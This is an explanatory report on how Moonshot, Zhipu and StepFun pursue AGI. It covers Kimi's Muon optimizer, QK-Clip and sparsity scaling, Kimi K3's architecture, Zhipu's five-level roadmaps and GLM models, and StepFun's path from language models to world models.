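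Yang's idea of AGI also became more open-ended. In interviews in 2026, he described it as a climb that may have no summit. On that view, no particular model would count as achieving AGI, and it makes much less sense to ask whether scaling is enough to reach it. It would also be almost impossible for Moonshot to fail at such a goal, so its progress has to be judged by its models.

### Muon

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot pursued token efficiency. The most important change was to the optimizer. Most developers used AdamW, which scales each parameter's adjustment separately, based on the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Moonshot used Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues had published in late 2024. Most of a model's parameters are arranged in matrices, large tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another, and Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole.

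For a matrix W with n rows and m columns, each step works like this:

M = μM_previous + G

O = 0.2 × √max(n, m) × NewtonSchulz(M)

W_new = W − η(O + λW)

- G is the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each number in W changed slightly.
- M accumulates recent gradients, with μ setting how quickly old ones fade.
- η is the learning rate, and λ shrinks the parameters a little at each step to stop them from growing too large.

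The Newton–Schulz step distinguishes Muon from other optimizers. Any matrix can be split into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Suppose M has three directions with strengths of 100, 10 and 1. An optimizer that followed M directly would move W a hundred times as far along the first as along the third. Newton–Schulz uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication to bring all the strengths close to 1, so W moves about equally far along each direction. One likely reason this helps is that the weak directions include rare patterns that the model would otherwise learn slowly.

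The factor 0.2 × √max(n, m) keeps step sizes consistent across matrices of different shapes. Once all the strengths are 1, a typical entry of the matrix has size 1/√max(n, m), so without the factor, large matrices would get tiny adjustments. Multiplying by the factor brings the typical entry to 0.2, about what AdamW produces, so engineers can reuse their AdamW settings.

In experiments published in early 2025, Moonshot found that Muon needed about 52% as much computing as AdamW to reach the same error. For a model of fixed size, less computing means less training text, so Muon also improves token efficiency.

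### QK-Clip

Muon had a problem at larger scale that came from attention. For each token, an attention head (one of many units that work in parallel) computes two lists of numbers: a query, which represents the information to find in other tokens, and a key, which represents the information the token can provide to them. The head multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.

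Moonshot's researchers trained a trial model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, and saw the largest logits quickly pass 1,000. Attention weights depend on the exponential of the logits, so a token whose logit is just 20 higher than another's gets almost half a billion times the weight. Logits in the thousands can cause sudden jumps in error and sometimes ruin the training run.

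QK-Clip limits the logits by shrinking the parameters that produce them. After each step, it finds the largest logit in each head, S_max. If S_max is above a threshold τ, which was 100 for K2, it multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √γ, where γ = τ/S_max. If S_max is 400, for example, γ is 0.25 and both matrices are halved. The logit is a product of the two, so on the same input it falls to 100. Heads below the threshold don't change. In K2, all heads share one part of the key, so QK-Clip leaves that part alone and multiplies the matching part of the query by γ.

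Moonshot's researchers found the older remedies unsuitable. Capping the logits directly still lets the underlying query-key products grow. Another method rescales the keys, but this doesn't suit K2 because its attention saves memory by never writing the keys out in full when the model is in use.

K2's largest logits rose to 100 early on, stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, and then declined on their own. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jump in error. QK-Clip let Moonshot use Muon on a model with a trillion parameters, though it didn't itself increase how much the model learned from each token.

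### Rephrased text

Moonshot also tried to get more out of its best text by having a language model rewrite it in different styles and from different perspectives. The researchers tested this on an early version of K2 using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.76% of the questions correctly after training on the original text ten times, 27.39% after training on one rewritten version ten times, and 28.94% after training on ten different rewritten versions once each.

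This slightly reduces the reliance on human data that Yang compared to a cable. The model produces new training text, but all the facts in it come from people. Moonshot rewrote each body of text at most twice for the actual training, and its researchers said they still had to work out how to rewrite text at large scale without introducing errors.

### The sparsity scaling law

The third source of efficiency in K2 was its mixture of experts. Moonshot defined sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token. Its researchers trained small models with 8 active experts and different totals, keeping the computing per token fixed, and found that error fell as the total rose. To reach a validation loss of 1.5 (the error on text held back from training), a model with sparsity 48 needed:

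- 1.69 times less computing than one with sparsity 8,
- 1.39 times less than one with sparsity 16,
- 1.15 times less than one with sparsity 32.

These are savings of about 41%, 28% and 13%. Each doubling of the expert pool cut the computing by somewhat under a fifth, with no clear slowdown over this range. The last saving is smaller because going from 32 to 48 is a smaller relative increase than going from 8 to 16.

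Each doubling of sparsity also nearly doubles the experts' memory use and makes the system harder to run. Moonshot tested a sparsity of 64 but chose 48 for K2, which has 384 experts, 8 of them active. DeepSeek-V3, whose design K2 largely follows, has a sparsity of 32. K2 has 54% more total parameters than V3 but about an eighth fewer active ones. The experiments used roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, thousands of times less than K2, so Moonshot was relying on the pattern to hold far beyond the range it had measured.

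Moonshot also decided against doubling the number of attention heads in K2, because agents often work with long inputs. Doubling them lowered the error by 0.5% to 1.2%, but with an input of 128,000 tokens it raised the computing needed to run the model by 83%.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Kimi K3 is much larger than K2 and has a different architecture. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active for each token, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026). That is about 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2, which had 32.6 billion.

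The first change was to attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computing. Three quarters of K3's attention layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that this memory is a matrix linking keys to values, much as a notebook might pair questions with answers. When a new token arrives, the layer looks up the value stored for that token's key and writes in only the correction. It also fades old entries, at rates that can differ between parts of the memory. The computing in these layers then grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But a memory of fixed size must lose some details, so every fourth layer still uses full attention.

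The second change, Attention Residuals, alters how information passes between layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, and in a network with 93 layers the early contributions get diluted. With Attention Residuals, each layer learns how much weight to give the outputs of earlier layers. Letting every layer use the output of every earlier layer would have required too much memory and communication between chips, so Moonshot grouped the layers into blocks of up to twelve and let each layer use the combined outputs of earlier blocks. According to SemiAnalysis, this makes computing 1.25 times as efficient and adds about 4% overhead when training is spread over many chips.

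K3 also has 896 experts, 16 of them active, which makes its sparsity 56. According to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report*, Moonshot kept the traffic between chips manageable by compressing each token's list of 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts and expanding the result afterwards. With so many experts, some also get far more work than others. The usual remedy adjusts the router's settings by a fixed amount at each step, while K3 directly calculates the settings that would give each expert its share of the work.

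Moonshot expanded reinforcement learning at the same time. It trained nine specialist models, covering three broad kinds of task at three levels of thinking effort, and then trained a single model to imitate all nine, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Agents practised in isolated virtual computers, of which Moonshot created 51.2 million during training and evaluation. This looks a lot like the future Yang described in 2024, in which running a model becomes part of training it. But the training still relies on data from the web, because the software that generates the tasks draws on papers, blog posts and code found there.

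### How Moonshot measured the 2.5-fold gain

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2. According to Neurohive, this means that K3's methods reach the same error on held-out text with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP. It doesn't mean that K3 is 2.5 times as capable or cost 2.5 times less to train.

Moonshot made the comparison fairer by first retuning the batch size, the learning rate, the shape of the model and the amount of text per parameter. When the researchers compared two schedules for lowering the learning rate during training, the best settings for each were very different, so they tuned each schedule separately before concluding that one was better.

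The 2.5 figure reflects every change, including those to the data. If Attention Residuals contributed a factor of 1.25 and the gains multiply, the other changes together contributed a factor of two. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of that came from architecture and how much from better text or tuning. Moonshot published K3's parameters and code but not its training data, so others can't fully repeat the measurement.

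*Complex KDA* (2026), a paper from outside Moonshot, fitted scaling laws to Kimi Delta Attention, a modified version of it and ordinary transformers, in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The curves predicted the error of the largest models well. But designs with a fixed-size memory, such as Kimi Delta Attention, lost some of their advantage when small models were trained on far more text than is optimal, and the researchers cautioned that larger experiments could noticeably change the fitted numbers.

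As a rough guide, the 2022 equation implies that a 2.5-fold efficiency gain cuts the reducible error by about 13%. Halving that error through efficiency alone would take about five such successive gains.

### Retreat or acceleration

Moonshot's interest in efficiency could be a retreat from scaling. The company turned to token efficiency because good text was running short, and it has fewer chips than its American rivals, which gives it an obvious reason to say that piling up resources is out of date. Its latest improvement also came without any increase in scale. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3. DeepSeek's updated V4.1-Flash has about half as many parameters as Moonshot's trillion-parameter K2.6 but beat it on the same test.

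The other reading is that efficiency lets Moonshot scale faster. Yang described it this way in 2024, saying that companies were all following the scaling law and competing to change the relationships inside it. Mixture of experts was one change, and synthetic data, which allowed more text for the same computing, was another. Moonshot then used its efficiency gains to train a bigger model. If it trained K3 on as much text as K2, the training took roughly 3.2 times as much computing. In that case, given the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, K2's methods would have needed about eight times K2's computing to get the same result.

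What Moonshot wrote about K3 also fits this reading better than it fits a retreat from scaling. In the launch post, Moonshot boasts of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" and says that Kimi models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's researchers complain in the report's introduction that open developers have improved reinforcement learning and thinking time while their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. They expect the gap to the best closed models to widen unless pretraining catches up.

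*JFinBench* also gives this view some support. Across nine open models, scores rose with total parameters (correlation 0.82). But a comparison of nine models from different companies can't isolate the effect of size. The exam also depends heavily on knowledge, which favours models that can store a lot of it.

The second reading is stronger, at least up to K3. Raschka observes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that nearly all of K3's new components, except Attention Residuals, are more efficient versions of existing ones. These more efficient versions get more from the same amount of computing, but Moonshot still increased the amount it used. Moonshot itself says K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models at the time, so the company has little reason to think it has scaled enough.

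## Zhipu AI: levels of ability modelled on human cognition

Zhipu's slogan is 让机器像人一样思考, literally "let machines think like people". The usual English version is "teaching machines to think like humans", as in the South China Morning Post's *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology*. Zhipu's legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* called "enabling machines to think like humans" its "sole objective" since 2019. Before its January 2026 listing, the company told investors that it wanted to teach machines to think like humans "and benefit humanity with reliable AI".

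AGI usually means AI that can do what humans do as well as they can, whatever methods it uses. Zhipu leans toward AI that also thinks the way humans do, and plans its research by asking which human mental abilities its models still lack. But its co-founder Tang Jie doesn't treat the human mind as a limit. In his keynote at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that computers can already store more than people, run more complex logic and search faster. He said that combining these strengths might produce "superintelligence", at least in some areas.

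### The Tsinghua plan

Tang's laboratory at Tsinghua University used to work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. In 2019 the laboratory was doing well internationally in this field, but Tang paused the work and moved everyone to large models. Zhipu grew out of the laboratory that June.

Tang's Chinese slides, *Super intelligence*, include a diagram of a five-year plan, begun in 2019, for a "cognitive large model". He divided it into System 1 and System 2, psychologists' names for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The plan combined very large-scale pretraining with a memory model for knowledge, cognitive reasoning, and a model that detects errors and feeds them back.

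One example in the slides shows why fast association isn't enough. The question is who directed the 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. A page about the café leads to two films, *Old School* and *Gone in 60 Seconds*, and an intuitive guess might pick either. To answer correctly, the system has to look up both films, rule out *Gone in 60 Seconds* because it came out in 2000, and then find the director of *Old School*, Todd Phillips.

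The diagram is weak evidence of what Tang planned in 2019, because it includes GLM-130B and ChatGLM, models that Zhipu released in 2022 and 2023. He must have drawn or updated this version later. Tang also looked to OpenAI as a guide, not only to the human mind. The next slide credits OpenAI with leading research on AGI, and in *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, Tang (2024) presented ChatGLM as an open alternative to ChatGPT, whose techniques had become "a secret to all".

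### Two five-level schemes

Zhipu has published two different five-level routes to AGI. Zhang Fan, its chief operating officer at the time, presented one at a conference in December 2024, and QbitAI (2024) printed his talk. Zhipu gave the other to investors a year later, when it was about to list its shares.

| Level | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language. Zhipu's models were already very good and could "basically" pass the Turing test. | Pre-training: machines learn to understand, write and speak human languages. Zhipu's example was GLM-130B. |
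| 2 | Solving complex problems through deep thinking. OpenAI's o1 showed that this ability had begun to appear. | Alignment and reasoning: machines follow human intentions, reason and plan. Zhipu's example was ChatGLM. |
| 3 | Using tools, including the screens of phones, computers and even cars. Zhipu had released an agent that did this. | Self-learning: machines learn from what they thought and did by criticising and reflecting on it. Zhipu's example was the agent AutoGLM Rumination. |
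| 4 | Self-learning. Zhipu was trying to solve this with projects called GLM-Zero and GLM-OS. | Self-perception: machines develop their own attitudes and emotions by observing their behaviour, without human supervision. Zhipu was "advancing towards" it. |
| 5 | Surpassing humans, with the ability to investigate the laws of science and the origin of the world. Zhang said this level had no very clear definition yet. | Consciousness: machines become aware of their internal and external existence. Zhipu was "advancing towards" this too. |

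Zhang presented the 2024 scheme as Zhipu's own interpretation of OpenAI's levels from earlier that year, which were chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The first three levels match closely, but OpenAI's last level is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, while Zhipu's 2025 scheme ends with consciousness, which is not among OpenAI's levels.

Zhang gave a good reason for including self-learning. People can label data to bring a machine up to their own level, but not to take it further, so the machine then needs another source of knowledge. Any company that wants to go beyond human ability faces this obstacle.

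The 2025 scheme is harder to justify as a route to AGI. In Liang Wenfeng's order for DeepSeek, each step makes the next one easier. Zhipu gave no comparable reason why a machine that learns from its own work should next develop emotions, or what it would need them for. Zhipu's order is also close to the reverse of human development, although Tang compared the progress of language models with a child who first memorises knowledge from books and then learns to reason. Children have feelings and are aware of the world long before they can read.

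Zhipu also didn't make clear where AGI begins. It presented the 2025 scheme under the heading "How We Define AGI", which suggests that AGI is the final level and requires consciousness. On that reading, a machine that did every job better than people but wasn't conscious would not count as AGI. The GLM-4.5 technical report, reprinted with a Chinese translation as *GLM 4.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025), uses a more ordinary definition of AGI as human-level cognitive ability across many fields.

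### Which levels can be tested

The only test named in either scheme is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Zhang gave no results, but researchers can run the test to check his claim about language. They can also check whether a model solves difficult problems or operates a phone, although Zhipu never said how well it must do either.

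Self-learning could be testable too, but Zhipu uses the term loosely. AutoGLM Rumination, released in March 2025, can search, reconsider and act for tens of minutes on a single task. That is useful, but an agent that corrects itself during a task hasn't learned anything lasting if it starts the next task with the same parameters and no record of the last one. Tang told the summit in January 2026 that models' memory and continual learning were still insufficient, only weeks after Zhipu had given investors its example of self-learning. The two statements are consistent only if Zhipu meant reflection within a task. A stricter test would be to correct a model's mistake, start a new session, and check whether the model avoids related mistakes a week later.

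The self-perception level closely resembles a theory by the psychologist Daryl Bem, in which people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do. Self-perception would be very hard to show in a language model, because the model was trained on many descriptions of human feelings and can produce convincing statements about its own feelings whether or not it has any. Zhipu's condition that this happen "without human supervision" doesn't solve the problem, because the training text comes from people.

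In his keynote, Tang said he wanted machines to explain their own behaviour, including why they produced some content and what their goals were. This is easier to test. For example, researchers could hide a hint in a question, confirm that it changed the model's answer, and check whether its explanation includes the hint. A model could pass this test without having any emotions. Tang thought self-awareness was possible and worth exploring, but called it a very difficult problem.

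Consciousness is the least testable of all. Zhipu acknowledged that the concept is complicated even for humans, and there is no agreed test for it in machines. The company said only that it was "advancing towards" consciousness. It gave no deadline and named no intermediate result, so no number of failures would disprove the claim.

At the same summit, Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent, raised this problem about self-learning. He asked what a system would have to do to convince people that it had learned by itself. He suggested a very profitable trading system or a solution to a scientific problem that humans had failed to solve. Others could check either result, though neither would prove that the system had learned by itself.

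Zhipu has since described its route in more practical terms. In its annual results, Knowledge Atlas Technology (Zhipu) expected casual AI programming to give way to "digital engineers" that plan and improve themselves, and then to models that complete very long tasks. This sequence leaves out emotions and consciousness, and it is a better guide to the company's progress because the length of the tasks a model can finish can be measured.

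### What Tang Jie expects from scaling

Tang said at the summit that Zhipu would probably keep scaling in 2026. He distinguished scaling the known, which means adding data and testing the limits of current methods, from scaling the unknown, which means new, undiscovered paradigms. The second is a call for research, since a company has to find a new paradigm before it can scale it.

In the panel discussion afterwards, he called plain scaling "the dumbest way" to improve a model, but said it still brought gains and raised the upper bound of intelligence. He objected to the cost, saying that training data had grown from perhaps 10 to 30 "TB" around early 2025 and could grow to 100, but that a company might spend one or two billion on this and get very little in return. ChinaTalk's translation uses terabytes, but he probably meant trillions of tokens, since Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion.

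On that reading, the equation that DeepMind's researchers fitted in 2022 shows what he was worried about. Its term for the error caused by too little data is 410.7/D^0.28, where D is the number of training tokens:

- With 10 trillion tokens, this error is about 0.094.
- With 30 trillion, it is about 0.069.
- With 100 trillion, it is about 0.049.

The first increase lowers the error by 0.025 for 20 trillion extra tokens, and the second lowers it by only 0.020 for 70 trillion. Each extra trillion in the second increase therefore lowers the error less than a quarter as much as in the first, though it takes the same amount of computing for a model of fixed size. These amounts of text are far beyond what DeepMind tested, so the exact figures are unreliable, but any curve of this shape gives the same pattern.

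Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* described the situation behind Tang's remarks as one in which the scaling law's returns were beginning to diminish. "Beginning" is misleading, because diminishing returns have been part of the law from the start. Tang's complaint is therefore not evidence that the law has stopped working, and he didn't claim it had.

He was also measured about reinforcement learning. When it became popular in 2024, many people saw good gains from continuing to train this way. By January 2026, he thought pushing it hard still helped, "but not that much".

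As a remedy, Tang proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", or how much intelligence a company gains per unit of investment. Zhipu used the phrase a month later, when it launched its model GLM-5. Its page for the model, *GLM-5*, calls scaling "still one of the most important ways" to improve the intelligence efficiency of AGI, but by Tang's definition, scaling an unchanged method usually makes this efficiency worse. Zhipu's researchers presumably meant that larger models are more intelligent, which Tang accepts.

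Tang doesn't expect scaling to stop helping, but he doesn't think it is enough for AGI. It is less clear whether he thinks AGI needs much larger models. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has also avoided choosing a single route. When the investor Fang Sanwen asked him whether computing, data or algorithms held AI back most, he said the answer changed over time, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. He said many people first thought better algorithms would lead straight to AGI, and later, as models grew, worried that the internet would run out of usable data.

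### What needs new methods

Tang told the summit that humans were still far ahead of AI in three areas: combining the senses, memory and continual learning, and reflection and self-awareness. The plan he dates to 2019 already included memory, reflection and error correction, so Zhipu has known about these gaps for years without closing them.

Tang described three levels of individual memory (short-term, working and long-term) and added a fourth, the knowledge that humanity records. If what he knows never reaches somewhere like Wikipedia, he said, it will be lost in a hundred years and would only be noise in training future models. Pretraining already gives models much of this recorded knowledge, and the text a model is currently reading works a bit like working memory. Models mostly lack an individual's long-term memory. In Liang's example, a new employee knows who Xiao Wang is. An assistant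 in that office has to remember this too, though nobody will write a Wikipedia article about Xiao Wang. A useful memory would therefore have to hold many things that Tang wouldn't count as knowledge.

Tang hoped to improve models' memory by redesigning them to handle very long inputs and compress knowledge more efficiently. He thought combining this with continual learning might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans".

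Tang wanted models to combine sight, sound and touch because an agent that works for hours on someone's phone or computer has to understand what it sees there. He said that once AI can finish such long tasks, it will be able to do a whole occupation instead of separate pieces of work, and only then can it move into the physical world. Zhipu added image understanding, one part of this goal, to its main model line with GLM-5.4 in November 2026.

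At the summit, Tang was sure that a new paradigm would emerge in 2026, though he admitted that it might not come from Zhipu. He named continual learning, memory and multimodality as candidates, but didn't say what result would count as a new paradigm. In May, Liang still knew of no working method for continual learning, so at least that part of Tang's forecast hadn't come true by then.

In July 2026 Tang set out a research programme called the "Touch High Plan". According to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, it includes "digital employees" that debate, review each other's code and allocate resources. It also includes "fully self training", in which AI systems create new knowledge by playing against each other, and safety constraints that grow stronger as models do. Tang also gave a simpler route than the five levels, in which AI is moving from perceiving to understanding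 and reasoning, with AGI as the next step.

Self-training is one answer to Zhang Fan's question about where knowledge comes from once people can't label the data. It is easiest to trust in games such as Go and in programming, where Zhipu has put much of its effort, because a computer can check the result. When two models debate a scientific idea, the more persuasive one may win even if it is wrong.

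### What Zhipu enlarged

GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, has 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Zhipu's researchers wanted a single model to be good at agent tasks, reasoning and programming. The model scored 91.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, according to *GLM 4.5技术报告英中对照版*.

For GLM-5, Zhipu more than doubled the total parameters, to 744 billion, but increased the active parameters by only about a quarter, to 40 billion. The training text also grew by about a quarter, from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took about 1.55 times as much computing as before. The 2022 equation would predict that this lowers the reducible error by only 6% or 7%, though it doesn't account for the extra inactive parameters.

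Zhipu also gave its models more practice. After GLM-4.5 launched, users asked it to build a playable version of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request, and the result was full of bugs. Tang said Zhipu responded by collecting many programming environments in which a model could write code, run it and learn from whether it worked, and by adding some worked examples. For GLM-5, the company used more than 10,000 real software engineering environments.

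### What Zhipu redesigned

GLM-5's changes to attention mostly reduce the computing resources needed for long inputs. When generating text, a model normally stores a key and a value for every earlier token in every attention head. Zhipu adopted a version of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Zhipu reports that this version, MLA-256, performs as well as GQA-8, a common alternative in which the heads share eight sets of keys and values, and needs much less memory.

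Zhipu also changed how it uses Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Muon normally evens out the adjustments across a whole matrix, even when that matrix contains the parameters of many attention heads. With Muon Split, Zhipu divides the matrix by head and evens out each part separately, so one head's adjustment no longer depends on the others. Zhipu credits Muon Split and MLA-256 for keeping its training stable, which Moonshot had relied on QK-Clip to do.

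The third change was DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small component that needs little compute first scores the earlier tokens, and full attention then covers only those that seem most relevant. If it chose 2,000 tokens out of 100,000, for example, full attention would cover only 2% of them, though the small component would still have to score them all. Zhipu told shareholders that sparse attention halved the cost of running the model with "zero performance degradation", but gave no test results in the announcement. "Zero" is probably too strong, because a model that skips most of the text will presumably miss something important now and then.

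Zhipu also redesigned reinforcement learning. In the simplest setup, a group of agents attempts tasks, and training continues only when they have all finished. If most take ten minutes and one takes three hours, many chips sit idle. Zhipu's software, Slime, lets some chips keep generating attempts while others train the model. But the model has often changed by the time an attempt arrives, so it learns from the choices of an older version of itself.

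Zhipu corrects for this with a ratio:

r = p_new / p_old

Here p_old is the probability that the older version gave to a token it wrote, and p_new is the probability the current version gives to the same token. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, r is 1.5, and training gives that choice more weight. But a very large or very small ratio means the two versions differ too much for the old attempt to be a good guide, so Zhipu's method limits the ratio's influence in both directions.

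These redesigns make it cheaper to train agents on long tasks, but neither they nor GLM-5.4's million-token input provides the lasting memory that Tang wants. Zhipu is still scaling, and the planned GLM-5.5 would have about four times as many total parameters as GLM-5.

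## StepFun: from language models to multimodal and world models

Jiang Daxin said in February 2025 that StepFun had worked toward AGI since its founding, according to 环球网's *阶跃星辰姜大昕:智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元*. Huxiu reports that two years earlier, while still at Microsoft, he had written a ten-page document urging the company to train its own large model, but Microsoft chose to keep backing OpenAI. Like Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, Jiang believes in scaling. He also thinks a model has to see, hear and eventually predict the physical world before it can become an AGI.

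StepFun's name comes from the step function, an early activation function in neural networks that outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. Huxiu adds that the Chinese word suggests sudden leaps and faster-than-linear growth, which suited the industry's belief in scaling laws. However, measured scaling laws are smooth curves with diminishing returns.

Jiang presented StepFun's first models in Shanghai on 23 March 2024. They were Step-1, a language model with about 100 billion parameters; Step-1V, which could also read images; and a preview of Step-2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. In June, Zhu Yibo, StepFun's head of systems, told reporters that China's demand for computing power would never end. He said "computing power, systems, data, and algorithms are the cores" of pursuing the scaling law, according to the South China Morning Post.

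In July, when StepFun released the finished Step-2, Jiang called a trillion parameters the "basic threshold" for AGI and multimodal models the only way to get there, according to Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series*. The second claim implies that no text-only model could reach AGI, however large. He also predicted models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, according to Tech Edition's *The founder says Chinese AI can thrive with bigger models*. That would be at least 70 times the size of Kimi K3. But he said that data, staff and "concerns about return on investment" might slow scaling, according to The Star's *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says startup founder* (2024).

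### The route from text to a world model

*AI Unicorn StepFun's Valuation Doubles in Six Months* describes a roadmap that starts with models that handle one kind of data, then moves to multimodal models, a model that both understands and generates, world models, and finally AGI. Huxiu says Jiang planned this route from the start.

A language model such as Step-1 predicts the next token in text, so it can learn that "broke" often follows "the glass fell and". But people rarely write down exactly where a glass stands on a table, because anyone in the room can see it. A model that learns only from text misses much of this physical detail.

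A multimodal model such as Step-1V can take a photograph of the table as input. Usually, an encoder turns the photograph into lists of numbers that the language model processes alongside the words of a question. The model still predicts only words, such as "yes, it is about to fall". Image generators produce pictures from words. Most are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures with captions as a guide. They can draw a broken glass, but they can't reliably work out whether this particular glass would break.

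A model that joins the two abilities could take the photograph and the words "push the glass" and predict what the table will look like afterwards, which requires both understanding the scene and drawing the result. In May 2025 Jiang called this combination crucial for building a world model and advancing toward AGI, according to zhangxinyue (2025) of TMTPost.

A world model repeats this kind of prediction over time. In its simplest form it learns a probability:

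P(s_next | s, a)

Here s is the current state of the environment, a is an action, and s_next is the state that follows. A robot with a good world model could compare the predicted results of pushing, lifting and leaving the glass, and choose an action before touching anything. This is the main reason to develop world models before building an AGI that can act in the physical world, although DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng thinks world models have little bearing on intelligence for now.

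### Why understanding and generation are hard to join

Understanding a picture and generating one require different information. A model should ignore the exact position of every hair when identifying a cat in a photograph, but it needs that kind of detail to draw a convincing cat. An encoder trained for understanding therefore tends to discard details that a generator needs, while one trained to reproduce pixels may keep so much detail that the meaning is hard to extract.

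The training methods also differ. A language model learns to predict tokens from a fixed list, while a diffusion model learns to predict continuous amounts of noise. When the same parameters do both, an adjustment that improves the generated images can make the answers worse.

One solution is to turn pictures into tokens too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) did this with Emu3, which uses next-token prediction for text, images and video. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. Emu3 turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture into 4,096 tokens, each chosen from 32,768 possibilities. The tokens take up about 7.7 kilobytes, roughly 1% of the size of the uncompressed picture, so some detail is lost.

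Even then, images can dominate the training. If a caption has 50 tokens and its picture has 4,096, almost 99% of the predictions in that example are of picture tokens. Developers can give those predictions less weight, but too little weight makes the generated images worse. Emu3 roughly matched specialised models of its time, such as the image generator SDXL, which is good evidence that a single method can work. But this result doesn't show that learning to generate images made the model better at reasoning, and StepFun's roadmap depends on something like that being true.

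StepFun got further with sound. In slides for a Chinese programming conference, 白宦成 (2025), a product manager at the company, described Step-Audio as a model with around 100 billion parameters that combined understanding and generation. Speech is easier than images in one respect, because its sounds come in a natural order, like words, while a picture has no natural first token.

### Does a video model learn physics?

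In February 2025 StepFun released Step-Video-T2V, a model with 30 billion parameters that makes clips of up to 204 frames from a written description. To reduce the computation required, it compresses video by a factor of 16 in height, 16 in width and 8 in time, and then learns to remove noise from the compressed version.

In their technical report, StepFun's researchers distinguished "translational" video models, which turn a description into matching footage, from "predictable" ones, which forecast what will happen next. They put current diffusion models, including their own, in the translational group, and they didn't call theirs a world model. A translational model can learn to match the words "falling glass" with footage without learning what makes a glass fall.

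*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* tested whether scale would close this gap. The researchers built a simple two-dimensional simulator of moving and colliding objects, so they knew the exact law behind every video, and trained diffusion models of several sizes on different amounts of footage. In situations like those in the training videos, larger models and more data brought the error close to zero. When the test combined familiar objects in new ways, training on a greater variety of combinations cut the share of physically abnormal videos from 67% to 10%.

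But scale didn't help when speeds or sizes fell outside the training range. The models seemed to copy the nearest example they had seen. A model trained only on slow and fast balls tended to make a medium-speed ball speed up or slow down to match one of those groups, though the law was that balls move at a constant speed.

These models were small and their world was very simple, so a much larger model trained on varied footage might do better. Still, the result casts some doubt on a roadmap in which better generation leads to a world model, because real footage will never cover every situation a robot meets, and the models failed to extend a simple rule to new cases.

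### Simulating, exploring and inducing

At Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2024, Jiang described progress toward AGI in another way. According to Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*, he said on a panel that AI would first simulate the world, then explore it, and finally induce its laws. He connected these phases with three systems of that year: OpenAI's GPT-4o, which handled text, images and sound in one model; version 12 of Tesla's driving software; and OpenAI's o1.

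In the simulating phase, a model learns to imitate what people have written, drawn or filmed. In the exploring phase, it acts and learns from the results, as in reinforcement learning. This can teach it things missing from its training data, such as what happens when a driver brakes a little later than anyone in the recordings did. Inducing means working out general laws from particular cases, including laws that humans haven't discovered. Jiang saw o1's slow, step-by-step thinking as a precondition for this.

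This account describes how a model should learn, whereas the roadmap lists only what it should handle. It also sets a high standard, since most people have never discovered a law of nature. A machine could match them at nearly all intellectual work without completing Jiang's last phase. The models failed the two-dimensional video tests, which are a small version of that phase.

### Larger models and worse mathematics

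Zhang Xiangyu, StepFun's chief scientist, gave a more direct reason to doubt that scaling is enough. He is a co-author of ResNet, a 2015 design that made it practical to train very deep neural networks. In a 2025 podcast interview with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun, he said his team had trained models of up to a trillion parameters and found that larger models were better at conversation and knew more. Their mathematical reasoning, however, improved with size at first, then levelled off, and then got worse.

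He blamed next-token prediction, which trains a model to match human text. People skip steps when they write out mathematics. A textbook may go straight from an equation to its solution because the reader can fill in the rest. A larger model imitates this habit more closely, so it skips more steps and makes more mistakes.

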